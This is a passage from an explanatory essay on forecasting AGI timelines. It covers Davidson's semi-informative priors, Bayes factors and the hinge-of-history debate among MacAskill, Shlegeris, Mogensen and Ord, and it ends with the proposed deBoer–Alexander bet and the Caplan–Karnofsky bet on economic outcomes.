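The early forecasts also depend on how one divides time into trials. With trials of one month, Laplace's rule gives a 99 per cent chance of success in the first ten years, and with trials of two years it gives 83 per cent. Davidson avoids this by choosing the chance of success over some fixed period, such as 10 per cent in the first 20 years, and then working out the chance per trial. Shorter trials then each get a smaller chance, so the forecast stays the same.

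### Four inputs

His version of the rule has four inputs, and Laplace's rule is one setting of them.

The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's value is 1/2. Davidson's central value is 1/300 for a trial of one calendar year, which implies a 25 per cent chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research.

The number of *virtual successes* controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

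1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 too large, because 50 years without success is unsurprising. He prefers values between a half, used in the Jeffreys prior, and one, used in Laplace's.

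The *start date* is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but also considers 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a machine that was, by some estimates, as powerful as the human brain.

The *definition of a trial* is the choice of clock. It can be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing.

With one virtual success, the four inputs reduce to a simple formula. Let m be the number of trials within which one would originally have given success an even chance, which is N − 1. If n trials have failed and k more are coming, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

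**k/(m + n + k)**.

This is the general form of Laplace's rule that Wagenmakers and colleagues give, with m in place of their α. For calendar years, m is 299, n is 64 and k is 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input. At 1/50 the forecast is 12 per cent, and at 1/3,000 it is 0.5 per cent. Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of cases.

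- *Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build.* He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he allows for that and suggests 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic alternative.
- *Technologies that transformed work and society.* He assumes that history contains two such changes and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technical progress. AGI is only one possible change of this kind, so its chance should be below 1/130.
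- *Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.* If ten of them would be transformative and one expects fewer than half of one to arrive within ten years, the figure for each should be below 1/100.
- *Well-known mathematical conjectures.* An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year.

He considers the first group the most relevant and the last group the least, although the last group has the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

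The third group addresses MacAskill's worry about too many hypotheses. When a method is applied to many inventions, the results should add up to a believable total. Davidson also says his method doesn't make the philosopher's stone likely, because people have sought it for much longer, no serious field is working on it now, and it may well be impossible.

### Starting in 5000 BC

Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work for as long as societies have existed. If the count starts in 5000 BC, about 7,000 years of failure precede 2021, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

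That calculation counts in plain years, as deBoer did. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year, with the average year since 1956 counting as one. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then contains only 168 trials if years are weighted by population, 220 if they are weighted by the percentage growth of the world economy, and 139 if they are weighted by the growth of French output per person, his measure of technical progress at the frontier. All three weightings give a forecast of about 3 per cent. Nearly all the difference between 0.2 and 4.2 per cent came from counting ancient years at full weight.

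At this first-trial probability, a later start date changes the forecast little. Counting from 2000 raises it only to 4.8 per cent, because 64 failures are weak evidence against something expected to take 300 years.

### Counting research

Twice as many people working on a problem should get further in a year, so Davidson next counts researcher-years, each a year's work by one person. He treats each *1 per cent increase* in the total so far as a trial, rather than each researcher-year. The justification comes from a standard economic model of research, in four steps.

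1. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Technology advances at the rate dA/dt = δLAᵠ, where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress.
2. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, but technology kept growing at a roughly constant percentage rate. This suggests that φ is less than 1.
3. If so, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total research done so far. Each 1 per cent increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, the increase is 2.01 per cent.
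4. Assume that each 1 per cent rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI. It follows that each 1 per cent rise in R is too.

The fourth step is an assumption about inventions, similar to Alexander's suspicion that they depend on proportional advance. Davidson defends the assumption partly by saying that he doesn't know how much research is needed, even to within a factor of ten.

Counting each researcher-year as a separate trial has the same faults as the clock of accumulated output. With Laplace's first-trial probability, it raises the forecast from 20 to 71 per cent. Even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, the estimated chance of success in the next year would not have fallen.

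If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, steady growth produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more. Davidson takes 4.3 per cent a year as typical, the rate at which the effective number of American researchers grew from 1930 to 2014. At that rate the total doubles about every 16 years. The number of AI papers had been growing by 11.4 per cent a year for two decades, so he assumes 11 per cent growth for AI researchers, which doubles the total in less than seven years.

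A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years after that as 40. The formula gives

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8 per cent.

The chance less than doubles although the number of coming trials rises 2.5-fold, because the number of past failures rises by the same factor.

If the number of researchers stopped growing, trials would become rarer but continue, because researchers would still be adding to the total effort. A slowdown like the one deBoer describes would therefore lower this forecast but not bring it to zero, as it could if time were measured by the log of output.

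### Counting computing power

Many researchers think computing power is the main cause of progress in AI, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

He measures the growth of this quantity from the computation one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Together these make about 59 doublings in 64 years. He expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and spending on the largest run to reach $100 million on his cautious assumption or $100 billion on his aggressive one. Combined with the fall in price, this spending implies 11 or 21 more doublings, respectively.

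To use these numbers, Davidson needs to convert doublings of computing power into years of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power. Total AI research roughly doubled in the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equal to five doublings of computing power, which makes each doubling of computing power equal to about 3.3 ordinary years of research. The past then counts as 193 ordinary years, and the period to 2036 counts as 36 on the cautious assumption and 69 on the aggressive one. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent on the cautious assumption and 12 per cent on the aggressive one, with an average just under 10.

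His central figure for computing power is 15 per cent, but the rest of the increase comes from averaging the result above with three others that use biology, not from changing the clock. One of them gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations. The other two use an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, 10⁴¹ operations, and start counting failures only when training runs reached 10²¹ operations, which leaves very few failures to count. He admits that these estimates depart somewhat from the spirit of the report, since the person in isolation wasn't supposed to know how anyone might build AGI.

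Changing only the clock raises the forecast from about 4 per cent to 8 per cent for research and 10 per cent for computing power. These forecasts differ much less than those from Laplace's rule, which ranged from 0.05 to 95 per cent depending on the clock. The main reason is m, because an initial expected wait of 299 years makes it harder for either the past failures or the coming trials to dominate the answer.

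### From 1 to 18 per cent

Davidson combines the three clocks and also gives some weight to AGI being impossible. His low, central and high estimates use these inputs.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
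| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The weighted average of 4, 8 and 15 per cent, with 30 per cent on each, is 8.1 per cent. Davidson also adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020, as one should when the priors are rival hypotheses. That failure had an 82 per cent chance under the rule based on calendar years and a 65 per cent chance under the rule based on research, so the adjustment shifts weight from the second rule to the first. The adjusted result is 7.5 per cent, which he rounds to 8.

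This adjustment can make a more hopeful prior produce a lower forecast. Suppose one starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. Under that rule, 64 failures in a row had only a 1 in 65 chance, so by 2020 the chance that AGI is impossible has risen to 94 per cent, and the forecast for 2036 is about 1 per cent. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead, the chance that AGI is impossible rises only to 29 per cent, and the forecast is 6 per cent.

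Davidson also concludes that researchers' long record of failure doesn't show that AGI must be far off, as some people claim. It rules out great confidence that AGI is near, but it can't by itself justify a forecast as low as 1 per cent. His low estimate comes almost entirely from assuming that AGI was very hard to begin with, and the 64 failures barely change it.

### Objections

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the report with diagrams and says that the framework depends very heavily on the first-trial probability. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, that it has no sensible probability, and that the method is therefore "useless". The lack of a clear-cut first trial is easy to address, because one can replace the first-trial probability with the length of time within which one would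 have expected an even chance of success. Defending any particular length is much harder. Davidson says that other people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more, which would change the calendar-year forecast almost in proportion.

Another objection is that research isn't a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, since people had to make many other discoveries first. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. This made success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later, so the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 with two achievements and 6.9 with a hundred. When the achievements had to come in order, the yearly chance after 50 years was within a factor of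 two of the simple model's.

This reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson's imaginary forecaster can't know this, but a real one might. If three independent achievements remained in 2020, and researchers had been attempting each since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give a chance of only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of all three being achieved.

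In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Robin Hanson complained that readers of papers like Davidson's report have to search the text for key assumptions. He also feared that the model is least reliable where Davidson uses it most. If the true probabilities are concentrated around some later date, a curve that falls steadily from the start will be least accurate for the earliest arrivals. The estimate of 4 per cent within 16 years is open to this objection, because it comes from a model whose original expected wait was 299 years. The models with several achievements partly answer the criticism, but they don't cover every possible distribution.

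Another reviewer disliked expressing the uncertainty as a single probability, because this hides the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin one knows nothing about. The difference can matter when deciding whether to prepare for AGI, since a cautious person may want to guard against the worst plausible case even if the average forecast is low. Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version.

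### The forecast in 2026

Six more years have passed without AGI in Davidson's sense. On the calendar-year clock, n is now 70 and k is 10, so the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2 per cent (16/379) to 2.6 per cent (10/379). Almost all of this fall comes from the shorter time remaining. The chance over the next 16 years, to 2042, is still 4.2 per cent.

If AI research has kept growing at 11 per cent a year, the researcher-year forecast for 2036 falls from 8 to 5 per cent. If growth rose after 2020 to 21 per cent, the highest rate in any of Davidson's sources, and stays there, the forecast is still about 8 per cent, because the faster growth makes up for the six lost years.

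The forecast based on computing power is not very sensitive to spending. With the other assumptions unchanged, the original forecast for 2036 is 9 per cent if the largest training run reaches Davidson's central figure of $1 billion, 12 per cent if it reaches $100 billion and 14 per cent if it reaches $1 trillion. Each tenfold increase adds only about two percentage points, because the forecast is based on the number of doublings in computing power, and there have already been 59. Even a very large error in his spending forecast therefore matters less than a threefold change in the first-trial probability.

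The calculation deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, which matters more than any of these updates. Davidson expected this evidence to lower the forecast for the first few years, since the systems of 2020 were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by 2025 for that reason cut his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. But such evidence can also raise a forecast. In a review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of those that ignore the details of the technology, and found that models that use them gave earlier dates. One based on the computing needs of the brain had a median of 2052, whereas Davidson's central estimate is only a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100.

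## Adding the evidence and allowing for bias

Davidson's imaginary forecaster knew nothing about what AI systems can do. Everyone else has to decide how far such evidence should move them, which depends heavily on their prior. MacAskill offers two benchmarks for the strength of evidence. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has, under reasonable assumptions, a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. The table applies these two factors to MacAskill's early prior of 1 in 100,000 for the present century and to Ord's priors of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20, which he got from Laplace's rule by counting centuries and people respectively.

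| Prior | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 | Factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 99,999 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% | 1,999 |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 19 |

Suppose two people see the same decisive evidence that this century is the exceptional one. The first, who started with a probability of 1 in 100,000, is still 99.9 per cent sure that it isn't, while the second, who started at 1 in 20, now thinks it probably is. They can agree on every fact and on how strong the evidence is, yet their final probabilities differ 840-fold.

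MacAskill thought the case for an imminent lock-in or an unusually dangerous time was far from decisive. It consisted of informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics had examined, and he saw no reason to give them more weight than a well-run trial.

### The argument from suspicion

MacAskill also had a reason to distrust the evidence itself. He calls the claim that we live at the most influential time ever fishy, because bias or bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. He wouldn't be as suspicious of the conclusion that ours is the 1,047th most influential century. Similarly, people who deal out a pack of cards in perfect order, suit by suit, suspect that nobody shuffled it, but they don't doubt a jumbled order. Either order has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸ after a good shuffle, but only the perfect one has a likely rival explanation.

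He guessed that people at the real hinge of history would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, while people at other times would have equally convincing evidence about 1 per cent of the time, or in one century out of the past hundred. He thought this was generous to the hinge hypothesis, given how momentous the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars must have seemed. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

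If false alarms occur at a rate f, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/f. This limit applies however good an argument looks, because the person following it may have made a mistake. Suppose someone reasons badly about such questions one time in ten, and bad reasoning leads to the answer "this is the hinge" one time in ten, whatever the truth, while good reasoning is always right. The false-alarm rate is then 1 per cent and the Bayes factor is 91. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, this person is right about once in every 1,100 times they say the hinge has come, so a mistake is by far the most likely explanation. With a prior of 1 in 20, they are right 83 per cent of the times they say it.

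So this kind of suspicion mostly restates the low prior. It is a good reason to limit how much any argument can change our minds, but someone who thinks the prior should be 1 in 20 can accept everything MacAskill writes about fallible reasoning and still conclude that the claim is probably true.

Some of his examples may not be false alarms either. If the claim is that one's own century is the most influential ever, nearly all of them must be false alarms, because only one century can be. But people who thought in 1850 that economic growth was changing permanently were right.

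### DeBoer's case from psychology

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer makes a similar argument without the numbers. He attributes the excitement about AI partly to our habit of overrating our own time and partly to widespread dissatisfaction with modern life. He compares it with past hopes of deliverance. A teenage Xhosa girl persuaded her people that killing their cattle would drive out the British, and the killing caused a famine. The Jacobins expected a republic of perfect virtue. Those who predict an upheaval today reply that they are right where earlier prophets were wrong because they are cleverer. DeBoer points out that the earlier prophets thought so too. He includes himself among those who have to resist the temptation to overrate their own time.

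If people in every age feel that their time is special, the false-alarm rate for that *feeling* is close to 1, and so is its Bayes factor. One should then ignore the feeling. But a Bayes factor of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, so the bias is not evidence that our time is ordinary.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how one describes the evidence. Many ages have had prophets, but no age before 1945 had weapons that could destroy a city in a second. That detail matters because it bears on whether humanity could destroy itself. Other details, such as the names of current presidents, are unique to our time but prove nothing. A detail is evidence that the event is near if it would be more common when the event is near than when it isn't.

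DeBoer's better evidence is the record of failed predictions about technology. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he recalled a distinguished geneticist assuring his class in 1998 that, thanks to the Human Genome Project, nobody would work as a doctor a decade later. Experts with inside knowledge were badly wrong. To get a false-alarm rate from such cases, however, one would need a full list of confident predictions, including those that came true. One would also want to know how often experts failed to predict a change that did come.

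There is also a bias in the other direction. As deBoer describes in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, people get used to remarkable things so quickly that an astonishingly ingenious new games console now seems dull. This habit tends to make them underrate changes that are already happening. Nobody has measured which of the two biases is larger.

### Is it more surprising to be early or to be important?

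Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, accepts that we should be suspicious of the hinge hypothesis if its prior is tiny, but he disputes that the prior is that small. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so is about one in ten trillion. Yet we can see that we are that early if humanity has such a future, and nobody demands extraordinary evidence that we are. Shlegeris assumes that about a tenth of everyone born so far is alive today, so given that we are early, it is only about ten times more surprising to live in the most important century as well.

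He concludes that the strange thing is how early in history we live. Someone who finds this too strange to believe should doubt that the future is long, or suspect that we live in a simulation of early history. The strangeness is not a reason to think that early people have little influence.

Shlegeris thinks there are good reasons to expect early times to matter. Humanity began as a small population on one planet, and a single disaster could have wiped it out. If people settle distant galaxies, no disaster could reach them all. A very long future is possible only if the risk of extinction falls almost to zero, so any period of high risk has to come near the beginning.

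Shlegeris also uses MacAskill's assumption of uniformity to reason from today's risk to humanity's future. If every century is about as dangerous as this one, and nuclear weapons alone give this one a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would last about 1,000 more centuries on average and would have almost no chance of lasting a million. In his early argument, MacAskill instead inferred a low risk today from a possible trillion-year future. Shlegeris's approach seems better, since we know more about present dangers than about the next trillion years.

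If the objection is right, it also undermines the plan of investing for later generations. Money saved earlier grows for longer, so people today could have far more influence through saving than nearly everyone who will ever live. By MacAskill's standard, that claim should be just as suspicious.

One reader of Shlegeris's argument pointed out that there are also reasons to expect later times to matter more, such as the growth of knowledge. Shlegeris partly agrees, and suspects that the year someone builds the first superintelligent AI will matter more than the year in which he was writing. He argues that a decisive century is plausible, but doesn't think the present decade is likely to be the most important one.

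### Mogensen on the trend in influence

MacAskill's second argument uses no prior and relies on evidence that knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about the likely size of the future, had no good way to predict the effects of his actions and held moral views that we would now deplore. MacAskill thinks we are also much better placed than people were in 1920 or even 1970. If influence has been rising for centuries because knowledge has grown, we should expect it to keep rising, and the most influential time is probably still to come.

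Mogensen replies that this argument commits MacAskill to an improbable claim of his own, that we are the most influential people *so far*. His prior for our being even among the top million was 1 in 100,000. By the standard MacAskill applies to the hinge hypothesis, only extraordinary evidence could establish such a claim, yet he accepts it after a few informal comparisons between us and our ancestors.

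Mogensen also doubts that people's influence has tended to grow over time. MacAskill compares us with people at several earlier dates, but gives little evidence that people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200, or people in 1200 more than people in 800. His comparisons would fit just as well if influence had stayed flat until one unusual recent period. Growing influence would also be surprising, since the past affects the future and never the reverse. MacAskill can say that influence has grown only because his definition leaves out what earlier people achieved by shaping the aims and opportunities of later ones.

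MacAskill may well be right that a well-informed altruist can do more good now than in 1600. If so, ordinary historical knowledge is enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000, so such priors are less of an obstacle than his two benchmarks suggest.

Alexander makes this point with the Hollywood sign. Few people are born in Los Angeles, but someone who grows up looking at the sign can easily believe they were. The city has about 3.9 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the prior probability of living there is about 1 in 2,100, close to deBoer's 1 in 3,000. Suppose that one in ten people in Los Angeles can see the sign from home, and that one in a million people elsewhere mistakenly think they can. The Bayes factor is then 100,000, and someone who thinks they can see the sign from home has a 98 per cent probability of living in Los Angeles.

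The example works best for claims about the present and the past. Anyone can check that people now have nuclear weapons, or that the economy has grown faster since 1800 than before. A transformation that hasn't happened yet can't be checked so directly. The evidence for it is more like a road sign to Los Angeles. Such signs are common for hundreds of miles around, so seeing one is much less informative about how soon a driver will arrive.

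### Counting growth only once

Rapid growth affects the prior if one measures history in people or output, and one can also cite it as evidence that our time is unusual. Doing both counts the growth twice.

Suppose that one great invention happened in the past 300,000 years. If it was equally likely to happen in any year, the chance that it came after 1981 is about 1 in 6,800. If we measure time by the logarithm of output instead, the chance is 11 per cent. Switching measures has the same effect as a Bayes factor of about 840. Someone might then treat the fact that growth since 1981 has been hundreds of times faster than average as new evidence, and multiply the odds by 840 again. That would raise the chance from 11 to 99 per cent, but it would count the rapid growth of output twice, since the logarithmic measure already includes it.

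The remedy is to compute each Bayes factor *given* what one has already used. If G is the record of growth, E is some further evidence and H is the claim, then

odds of H given G and E = odds of H given G × P(E if H and G) / P(E if not H, and G).

The comparison is now between periods with the same growth. One can ask whether the evidence would surprise a person who knew only the growth figures. They would expect a large economy to contain many scientists, patents and computers, so these add little evidence. But that person couldn't work out from the growth figures whether a computer program can write good software, so evidence on that question can add more.

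The same rule applies to deBoer's slowdown. On the logarithmic clock, slower growth already lowers the chance of a great invention in the coming decades, so he can't also cite the slowdown as separate evidence that nothing great is coming.

Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Four independent findings with a Bayes factor of 3 each have a combined factor of 81, but if all four follow from one underlying fact, the combined factor is still about 3. This is a serious problem with AI, where better models lead to higher test scores, more revenue, faster programming and more optimistic experts. And if one's clock is computing power, as in one version of Davidson's forecast, the prior already accounts for the growth of computing, but not for what AI systems do with it.

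### How strong would the evidence about AI have to be?

Ord's view has changed a good deal since he defended a prior of 1 in 20 per century. In 2026 he gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2038, meaning AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. The next table shows the chance that some of the earlier priors give to such an event in the twelve years to 2038, and the Bayes factor needed to raise that chance to a half. The first three rows use Laplace's rule and assume 136 million births a year and 3 per cent growth in output.

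| Starting point | Chance by 2038 | Factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Years, over 2,000 centuries | 1 in 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Births | 1.4% | 72 |
| Logarithm of output, since farming | 3.2% | 31 |
| Davidson's central estimate (for AGI by 2036) | 8% | 12 |

A factor of 31 would mean that AI systems as capable as today's are 31 times more likely to exist when a transformation is at most twelve years away than when it is further off. There are no past cases to check this figure against, but evidence of that strength is far easier to imagine than evidence with a factor of 17,000. For anyone who doesn't count in years, the argument depends on the evidence about AI and hardly at all on typicality.

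Ord is uncertain mainly because well-informed people disagree, and when two equally good judges disagree, neither should assume that the other is the one who is mistaken. He therefore recommends "broad timelines", and his own 80 per cent range runs from about 3 to about 100 years. He relies on expert opinion rather than on Laplace's rule or typicality. This second-hand evidence mixes what the experts know about AI with whatever priors they brought to it, and experts who have all studied the same graphs shouldn't count as independent witnesses.

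In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord added some direct evidence for a longer wait. AI systems master one test after another, but this doesn't show how many more abilities they would need. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the same rate. The largest recent gains have come in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and the system can learn from millions of attempts. Ord still thought a transformation within nine months was possible, though unlikely.

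### Trends, surveys and the speed of adoption

Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. His main argument is that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been growing exponentially, according to the evaluation group METR. This is direct evidence, though one has to assume that the trend will continue and that long tasks are what matters. The prior affects only the 25 per cent he gives to dates after 2045. Part of that is an allowance for the outside view and for the rule of thumb that nothing ever happens, which he admits to applying naively.

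The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, relies even more on recent data. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate programming, and each author chooses how to weight them. It finds that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

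Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has put the chance that AI will match the best human experts at nearly every mental task at about 10 per cent by some point in 2027 and 27 per cent by 2028, which he considers the most likely year. Suppose he then learned that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and judged this five times more likely if AI matching the best experts was coming by 2028 than if it wasn't. His 27 per cent would become 65 per cent, whereas a prior of 1 in 2,000 would rise only to about 1 in 400. Modest evidence can greatly change a forecast that is already that high, though faster research at one laboratory might not lead to AI that can do everything else.

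Surveys give a much wider range of dates. In two that Ord cites, from 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait was about 30 per cent shorter in the second survey, but the 80 per cent ranges of the combined forecasts still ran from years to centuries. Such forecasts mix the respondents' evidence with their priors, so one can't tell how much each contributed.

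In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different kind of case for slower change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that it will take decades to spread through the economy. Their argument depends on how technology spreads, not on our time being typical, so evidence from offices and hospitals could support or refute it.

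Alexander partly agrees about the delay. His median estimate is that AI will take ten years to go from being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them, partly because personal computers took about twenty years to spread through most workplaces. So people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may disagree much less about when most people will notice it.

DeBoer has also moved towards direct evidence. In the February 2026 interview he argued that the internet and smartphones changed society profoundly while American productivity and GDP kept growing at about their mid-1990s rates. He was wary of the figures for 2025, when productivity grew by 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the past decade. He asked for "more showing and less predicting" from those who expect a revolution. That is a fair demand of someone who claims the revolution has already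 begun, but it is less useful for deciding what to expect, because economic statistics can show a transformation only once it is under way.

### The wager that deBoer proposed

The $5,000 bet on a normal economy that deBoer offered Alexander in February 2026 would be settled on 14 February 2029. To win, deBoer would need every condition on a list to hold. According to *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, unemployment must be at most 18 per cent, and at least 68 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the labour force. *zeshen's Shortform* lists other conditions: no official category of occupation may lose half its jobs, GDP after inflation must stay between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its February 2026 level, and productivity may not grow by more than 8 per cent in any year.

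According to TBPN Digest, Alexander proposed ten years instead of three, and the two had not agreed on a bet. DeBoer saw the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. He had set his unemployment threshold at 18 per cent, a little worse than the 15 per cent he remembered from the 2008 financial crisis. The official rate peaked at 10 per cent, so the threshold favoured him even more than he thought.

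The forecasts that Alexander published four months later are consistent with his refusing a three-year timeframe. He gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, and a 25 per cent chance of taking less than three years after that to do half of all knowledge work. If these are independent, the chance of both is about 6 per cent, and even then AGI might not reach that share until the end of 2030. His probability of a fairly normal economy in February 2029 should therefore be at least 94 per cent. If deBoer is certain of a normal economy, seeing one would favour his view over Alexander's by a Bayes factor of at most 1.06, which is almost no evidence. It would count for more against people who expect mass unemployment within a couple of years, such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose prediction about jobs had prompted deBoer's challenge.

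Traders on Manifold gave deBoer only a 61 per cent chance of winning. He would lose if any single condition failed, so the remaining 39 per cent was not their estimate of the chance of economic upheaval. zeshen sided with him on every listed condition except the one about occupations, because some official categories are so small that one could easily lose half its jobs.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a simpler bet that both sides accepted. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling output in twenty years would require average growth of 7.2 per cent a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period.

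At these stakes, the bet is worth taking for Karnofsky if he thinks he has more than a 1 in 6 chance of winning. About 600 twenty-year periods have passed since farming began, so Laplace's rule gives him about a 1 in 600 chance, and he would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 120 to break even. If we measure history by the logarithm of output instead of in years, the next twenty years of ordinary growth would add 0.6 units to the 11 so far. The rule then gives him about a 5 per cent chance, and he would need a Bayes factor of only 3.7 to break even.
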